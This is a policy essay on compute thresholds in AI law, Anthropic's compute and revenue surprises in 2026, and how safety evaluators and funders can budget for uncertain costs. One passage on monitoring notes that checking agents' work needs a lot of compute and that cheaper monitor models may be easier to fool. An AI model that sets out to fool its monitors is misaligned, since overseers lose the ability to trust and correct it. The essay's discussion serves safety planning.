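A company's revenue is easy to check and doesn't depend on the price of chips, but it may reach the threshold only after the company has trained a powerful model. When OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it had not yet released ChatGPT, and its revenue would have fallen far short of $500 million. A well-funded start-up can be in the same position today. More importantly, California and New York apply the revenue test only to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations in training. The test therefore protects small companies from the heavier duties but doesn't cover a dangerous model trained with less compute.

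Legislators could instead regulate a large developer as a whole, including its smaller models and its research. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists such rules among the possible responses to distillation and reinforcement learning. They would suit an industry in which final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute, but they would still miss a small developer with a capable model.

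Newsom wanted regulators to look at a system's actual risks, and a law based on capability tests would cover a dangerous model however little it cost to train. Belfield objects that nobody can run the tests until the model exists. Developers would also have to pay for tests to find out whether the law applied to them. The agent evaluations that cost $35,600 per model would have added less than 1% to the cost of V3's final training run, but many academics couldn't afford them, and testing for weapons knowledge requires scarce experts.

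Another weakness of the EU's version is that its standard rises as models improve. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model with last year's best capabilities might therefore not qualify this year, even though it would be just as dangerous.

**Adjustable thresholds.** The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new act of the European Parliament. In California, a state department must recommend updates every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The department must favour definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify, which makes it harder to replace compute with a capability test. From 2028, New York's new oversight office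 can recommend changes in its yearly reports.

It isn't clear whether legislators should raise or lower the threshold, however. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they would have to cut it from 10^26 to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year to keep covering the same capability. To keep covering only the frontier, they would have to raise it to 4.6 × 10^26 over the same year, based on the growth rate in Epoch AI's median projection. The higher threshold is about 14 times the lower one.

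**Rules for distilled models.** The 2025 version of New York's law counted a model as a frontier model if a developer had spent more than $5 million on compute to distill it from one. That addressed the right problem, but the duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on frontier models in total, so a newcomer with one cheap distilled model would have been exempt. It would also be hard to prove where a model's training text came from. The amended definition in the New York Senate's *S. 8828* no longer mentions distillation.

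### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that nobody meant them to measure danger precisely. In Belfield's account, crossing the threshold only triggers closer scrutiny, and evaluations then show how risky the model is. The EU's recital likewise calls compute one approximation of capability and describes 10^25 as an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted and supplemented with benchmarks. On this view, some unnecessary paperwork for a harmless model above the threshold is tolerable.

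Treating the threshold as a first filter answers the complaint that it catches too many models better than the complaint that it misses cheap ones. Extra models can be screened out at the next stage, but the filter can't recover a model it has already excluded. In the EU, the Commission can bring such models back by designating them, if it has the staff to find them. California and New York have no equivalent, so a model below 10^26 operations stays outside both laws, however capable it is.

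A better argument for the state laws is that a given ability usually appears first in an expensive model. Companies above the threshold must report on the ability's risks, which gives governments some warning before cheap versions arrive. If the cost of an ability falls threefold each year, it drops from $100 million to $10 million in about two years. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that models made by smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

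## Cost surprises that safety institutions should plan for now

California's legislators allowed for being wrong when they wrote SB 53, but few of the labs, funders and research groups that misjudged the cost of frontier AI had done the same. Safety-oriented institutions can now foresee at least five possible surprises. Testing could require far more inference, compute could become scarce, and dangerous abilities could become cheap. Funding tied to the value of AI companies could surge or collapse, and AI could speed up AI research, leaving institutions less time to react.

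Anthropic's experience in 2026 is a good reason to plan for lower costs as well as higher ones, even though most early budgets were too low.

### Buying too much compute and buying too little

In February 2026 Amodei explained to Patel why Anthropic was not buying more compute. Its revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so he had to decide early in 2026 how much compute Anthropic would need at the end of 2027. If growth continued at the same rate, revenue would by then reach $1 trillion a year. But if he bought $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue came to $800 billion, he said, there was "no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". The same purchase would also bankrupt the company if the growth came a year late, or if it was fivefold instead of tenfold.

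Amodei also described a simple model with invented numbers. A company pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for research, so it makes a profit of $50 billion. Because the company commits to buying the compute in advance, demand determines how much is left for research. The middle row below is his example, and the other rows keep his ratio of $3 in revenue for every $1 of compute that serves customers.

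| Revenue | Compute for customers | Compute left for research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | Loss of $25 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | Profit of $50 billion |
| $240 billion | $80 billion | $20 billion | Profit of $140 billion |

A lab's safety research presumably comes out of its research budget. If serving more customers leaves less compute for research, a safety-focused company's safety researchers could have the least compute in its best year for sales.

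Anthropic soon made the mistake that Amodei had been less worried about, and planned for too little growth. He said in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*). Axios reported that Anthropic capped usage at busy times and that OpenAI responded by promising to double its own limits. To get more capacity quickly, Anthropic rented a Memphis data centre with 220,000 GPUs from SpaceX, a direct competitor. As a result, compute and infrastructure costs rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss (Makhana Mornings, 2026, *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus*).

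Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that sales growth slowed in the same quarter. Revenue was 47% higher than in the second quarter, which compounds to about 4.6-fold a year. Within three quarters, Anthropic's growth had fallen from 80-fold a year to slightly below fivefold, the rate Amodei said would ruin a company that had bought compute for tenfold growth.

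Anthropic's spending commitments had grown a great deal in the meantime. In February, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) compared Anthropic's plan to invest $50 billion in American data centres with Amazon's plan to spend $200 billion in 2026 alone. By the start of November, Anthropic's commitments came to $895.4 billion.

Amodei sees Anthropic's orders and accounts before anyone else, and he still couldn't predict its needs two quarters ahead. An evaluator whose workload depends on Anthropic's releases is unlikely to do better.

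### Testing that needs far more inference

Testing an AI agent already costs roughly ten times as much per model as running the large question sets of 2022 did, and the tasks keep getting longer. Evaluators also use more inference in their own work. METR used most of its free tokens from Anthropic for data analysis during its eleven-week assessment, according to Bot Mutiny. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also uses tokens from AI companies for engineering and research.

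Monitoring could need even more compute. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million frontier-model agents at once. If checking an hour of an agent's work takes as much compute as the work itself, checking 1% of the work would occupy another 330,000 to 1.7 million agents. A cheaper model could probably do much of the checking, but it might also be easier to fool.

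The best early sign would be a rise in the tokens needed to test a new model to the same standard as the last one. Small evaluators and academics are most exposed, particularly those who rely on free tokens, because a company short of compute might give fewer away. An evaluator can decide in advance what to cut first. For example, it might agree with its funders that once compute takes up a third of its budget, it will skip minor releases before it cuts staff or runs each test fewer times.

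### A budget with two very different futures

Suppose an evaluator somewhat larger than METR was in 2025 spends $8 million a year on staff and $2 million on compute. Staff costs stay the same, which is optimistic. Each year, the amount of compute it needs is multiplied by *q*, and the price of a given amount of work is multiplied by *p*. After *t* years its budget is:

total = $8 million + $2 million × (q × p)^t

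In every row below, the evaluator's needs triple each year (q = 3), and only the price changes.

| Price of the same work | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls threefold a year | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Falls 1.49-fold a year, as chips alone would allow | $12 million | $16 million | $24 million |
| Stays the same | $14 million | $26 million | $62 million |
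| Rises 30% a year | $16 million | $38 million | $127 million |

If the price stays the same, compute makes up $54 million of the $62 million budget in the third year. With the same staff, the evaluator would go from spending mostly on salaries to spending mostly on compute. If the price falls threefold, the budget doesn't change.

The evaluator cannot tell from its compute bill alone which path it is on. The bill might stay at $2 million because prices fell, or because staff could not afford all the tests they wanted and quietly dropped some. The evaluator needs to record separately how many tokens a full test of a new model takes and the newest model's price per token. It should also list the tests it skipped to save money, and count free tokens at their list price so that they don't look like a fall in costs.

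The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, but an evaluator testing a new frontier model has to pay that model's price. Cheaper models reduce only the cost of supporting work, such as grading answers, so the evaluator should track that cost separately.

These measurements would give a fairly early answer. A need that triples in a year grows by about 32% a quarter. After six months, the same testing would cost 73% more if prices had stayed the same, and no more if prices had been falling threefold a year. Half a year of data is noisy when only a few models come out, but a gap of that size should be visible.

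### Chips, memory and rented compute become scarce

Prices can also rise for reasons unrelated to testing. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year and identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. After such a rise, a $2 million budget buys 23% less compute. In April, Tech Brew (2026) quoted the head of a cloud company as saying that the power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for", and reported that OpenAI had cancelled its Sora video model partly to free up compute.

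Memory also makes up a larger share of the cost. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy, accounted for 63% of AI chip component costs in Epoch AI's May estimate, up from 52% in early 2024. If its price doubled, components would cost 63% more. Newer chips also carry more memory, so the higher share doesn't prove that its price has risen.

A few large labs could buy up much of the supply of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five.

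Even then, the world's total compute would grow nearly 16-fold in the first two and a half years, so the compute left for everyone else would still grow about 12-fold. Small buyers would more likely face high prices than an outright lack of chips. But the calculation assumes that the world keeps building data centres at that rate, and Epoch AI warns that spending on them is already close to $1 trillion a year and may not keep growing as fast.

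University groups and small nonprofits that rent computing power by the hour would notice a shortage first. They should watch the gap between short-term prices and multi-year contracts, which widens when buyers are desperate for capacity. While prices are normal, a research group can decide which experiments it would postpone in a shortage and which it would move to smaller models. Public computing programmes could reserve a fixed share of their machines for safety work, so researchers wouldn't have to argue for access during a shortage.

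### Dangerous abilities become cheap

Someone who wants to misuse a model usually needs only to run it. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips that could run 33–171 million frontier agents could run billions of agents using efficient open-weight models. It also considers open-weight models such as DeepSeek's not too far behind in quality. The cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls by roughly two-thirds each year, so more groups will be able to train their own.

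If frontier models became unexpectedly cheap to build, many safety researchers would welcome it, because their experiments would become cheaper too. But laws in California and New York would not cover these models, which would be a problem for regulators there. Evaluators whose access agreements are all with a few large labs would also have a problem. A company that withholds a risky model from sale would delay its availability only until someone else releases an equivalent.

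An evaluator could anticipate the change by rerunning its tests for dangerous abilities every quarter on the best open-weight models and recording how much a passing result costs. It could issue a warning when the first frontier model passes a test. Past gaps between closed and open-weight models suggest that governments and software companies would then have between three months and a year to prepare before open-weight models pass it too. They can agree beforehand who will receive the warning and who will pay for the defences. Publishing every result would be unwise, since a list of cheap models that pass the tests would also help attackers.

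### Funding that rises and falls with lab valuations

Much of the money that might go to AI safety is in Anthropic and OpenAI shares, so safety groups are exposed to the same risks as the labs' investors. The usual totals leave out some of those risks. Anthropic disclosed $150–175 billion in estimated compute payments on top of its $895.4 billion of commitments at the start of November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Epoch AI projected in June that the large cloud companies' investment would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026.

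Lenders cover part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt funding a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. In the largest deal, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

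Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to stop compute growth soon. The debt deal partly guaranteed by Broadcom gives funders an early indicator, because lenders may notice trouble at Anthropic before a foundation cuts its grants. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without the guarantee pays 8.5%. The lenders without the guarantee are also repaid last, so the guarantee explains only part of the difference. If lenders demand a much wider gap in the next such deal, they have become more worried about Anthropic's ability to pay.

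A rapid rise in funding can also do harm. Groups may hire faster than they can train people, or offer salaries they can pay only while share prices stay high.

Foundations can reduce both problems by basing their grants on the average value of their shares over three years. Suppose a foundation owns $1 billion of lab shares and gives away 5% of their value each year. The table leaves out the effect of the grants on the foundation's holdings.

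| Change in share value | Rule for grants | Year before | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 70% | Current value | $50 million | $15 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Falls 70% | Three-year average | $50 million | $38 million | $27 million | $15 million |
| Triples | Current value | $50 million | $150 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| Triples | Three-year average | $50 million | $83 million | $117 million | $150 million |

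With the average, grantees have two years to adjust, but after a crash the foundation gives away about 13% of its remaining wealth in the first year. Selling some of the shares early would be simpler, though the donor would miss any later gains on them.

A crash would probably make compute cheaper, because labs would try to get out of contracts and rent out chips they no longer needed. In a boom, donations and compute prices would tend to rise together. Lab shares are therefore a reasonable reserve for future compute bills but a poor one for salaries, which don't fall when the shares do.

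### AI-run research leaves less time to adapt

METR's November 2026 assessment is the best evidence on how much AI is speeding up research at a frontier lab. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

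Other ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's possible explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR's overall judgement was a doubling, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. These figures are for well-specified tasks that software can grade, and progress on messier work may have sped up less.

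METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. On a simple reading, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, so anyone relying on training compute as a warning sign would have missed it. Most forecasts of frontier AI since 2018, and most laws that use a threshold, treat compute as the main thing to watch.

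Researchers disagree about what happens next. Chan and Huamani report that METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop further acceleration, though AI could not yet make very important contributions to model training on its own. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) had already described economic models in which automated research compresses years of progress into months, as well as large disagreements about those models.

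Lines of code are a convenient indicator because companies publish them, but they are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. METR researcher Kwa (2026) concluded from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Other METR staff disagree. Repeating METR's measurement every few months would be more informative, but only the labs can allow that.

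The slowest institutions have the most to lose. If AI progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, California's yearly review of its threshold would cover about 23 months of progress at the old pace. To cover only 12 months of progress at that pace, an annual review would have to happen every nine months if progress is 1.3 times as fast, every six months if it is 1.9 times as fast, and every four months if it is 3 times as fast. METR's own assessment took eleven weeks, in which Anthropic may have made almost five months of progress at the old pace.

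Institutions that agree to hold reviews more often when the measured pace rises also have to agree on who measures it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic did not announce until 10 November that it had met its definition of AI-driven acceleration. If METR's suspicion was right, and both meant the same threshold, the warning came almost four months late. An outside evaluator with the right to declare that a threshold has been crossed could have shortened the delay, or at least forced Anthropic to explain it.

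Safety institutions can't count on AI development slowing down, though that would give everyone more time. Amodei called for a slowdown in a September essay, while METR was still working inside Anthropic, but the company seems unwilling to slow down alone.

### Planning without a reliable forecast

The evaluator in the example has to set next year's budget without knowing whether it will need $10 million or $62 million in three years. Averaging the two at equal odds gives $36 million, which is wrong in either case. Planning a decision for each outcome is more useful. The board could approve $10 million for the coming year and ask a funder to promise another $4 million if the cost of a full test rises by more than half within six months. The funder would know why it was committing the money and could use it for something else if prices fell.

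**Dated reviews.** Someone has to review the measurements on fixed dates, even in a busy month, so that nobody needs to admit a forecast is failing before the discussion can start. Two reviews a year would suit this evaluator. Each should compare the new figures with the assumptions the board wrote down last time, because people easily forget how confident they were.

If prices hold, the evaluator will need an extra $4 million in the first year, $16 million in the second and $52 million in the third. A $4 million reserve would cover the first year, but covering all three would take $72 million, more than seven times the original budget. A nonprofit of that size could not save that much. A reserve mostly gives the evaluator time to find new funding or cut back in an orderly way, which is still valuable because funders can take months to decide on a grant.

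**Compute contracts.** A fixed-price contract protects a buyer if prices rise but prevents it from benefiting if they fall. At today's price, a three-year contract for $2 million of computing a year costs $6 million. Buying the same computing year by year would cost about $4.2 million if prices fell 1.49-fold a year and $8 million if they rose 30% a year. The contract could lose the buyer $1.8 million or save it $2 million, before any discount for committing early. An evaluator would do well to sign for the minimum it is sure to need and rent the rest as needed.

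A small evaluator could also commit in stages, reserving a few months of capacity at a time with an option on more, although suppliers may charge extra for the option. The lenders in the TPU deal similarly release their money in about 16 instalments as the equipment arrives. A foundation could guarantee the rent for a group of evaluators, much as Broadcom does for Anthropic, so that a cloud company would accept a long contract from organisations with little financial history.

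Chips are useful only for models that an evaluator can run itself. METR can't load Claude or GPT onto rented GPUs, so for those models it would need a promise of tokens. The promise should cover testing each new model and not depend on the results. A fixed dollar amount would pay for fewer tests if tests grew longer.

### Charter clauses and the pressure to amend them

An institution can also write down what may and may not change if costs rise. In 2019, OpenAI could have said that it might sell products if its yearly compute bill passed $1 billion, but that it would remove the profit caps only with the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Such a clause separates concessions needed to cover higher costs from those that are merely convenient at the time. Drafting it also makes founders discuss the problem before anyone has billions of dollars at stake.

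A sceptic would reply that people amend these clauses as soon as they become expensive. OpenAI removed its caps in 2025, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. That same month, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported Amodei's admission that the company struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure. A clause about costs could even make matters worse. A lab's managers largely determine its compute bill when they decide how big a model to train, so they could trigger the clause themselves and then say they had no choice.

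Better drafting deals with part of this. The trigger could be the market price of a fixed amount of compute, which no single lab sets, although the largest buyers influence it. The clause could also require a public explanation and a waiting period. If the wait is long, though, an institution that urgently needs money could fail before it ends.

Who must consent to a change matters most. OpenAI's safeguards, which two attorneys general could defend, held up better than DeepMind's private agreement with Google. These are only two cases, but they suggest that a clause can survive if someone who gains nothing from the change has the power to block it. Anthropic would find such a rule harder to keep, because many of the people who may be able to overrule its Trust own shares that would gain value from the change.
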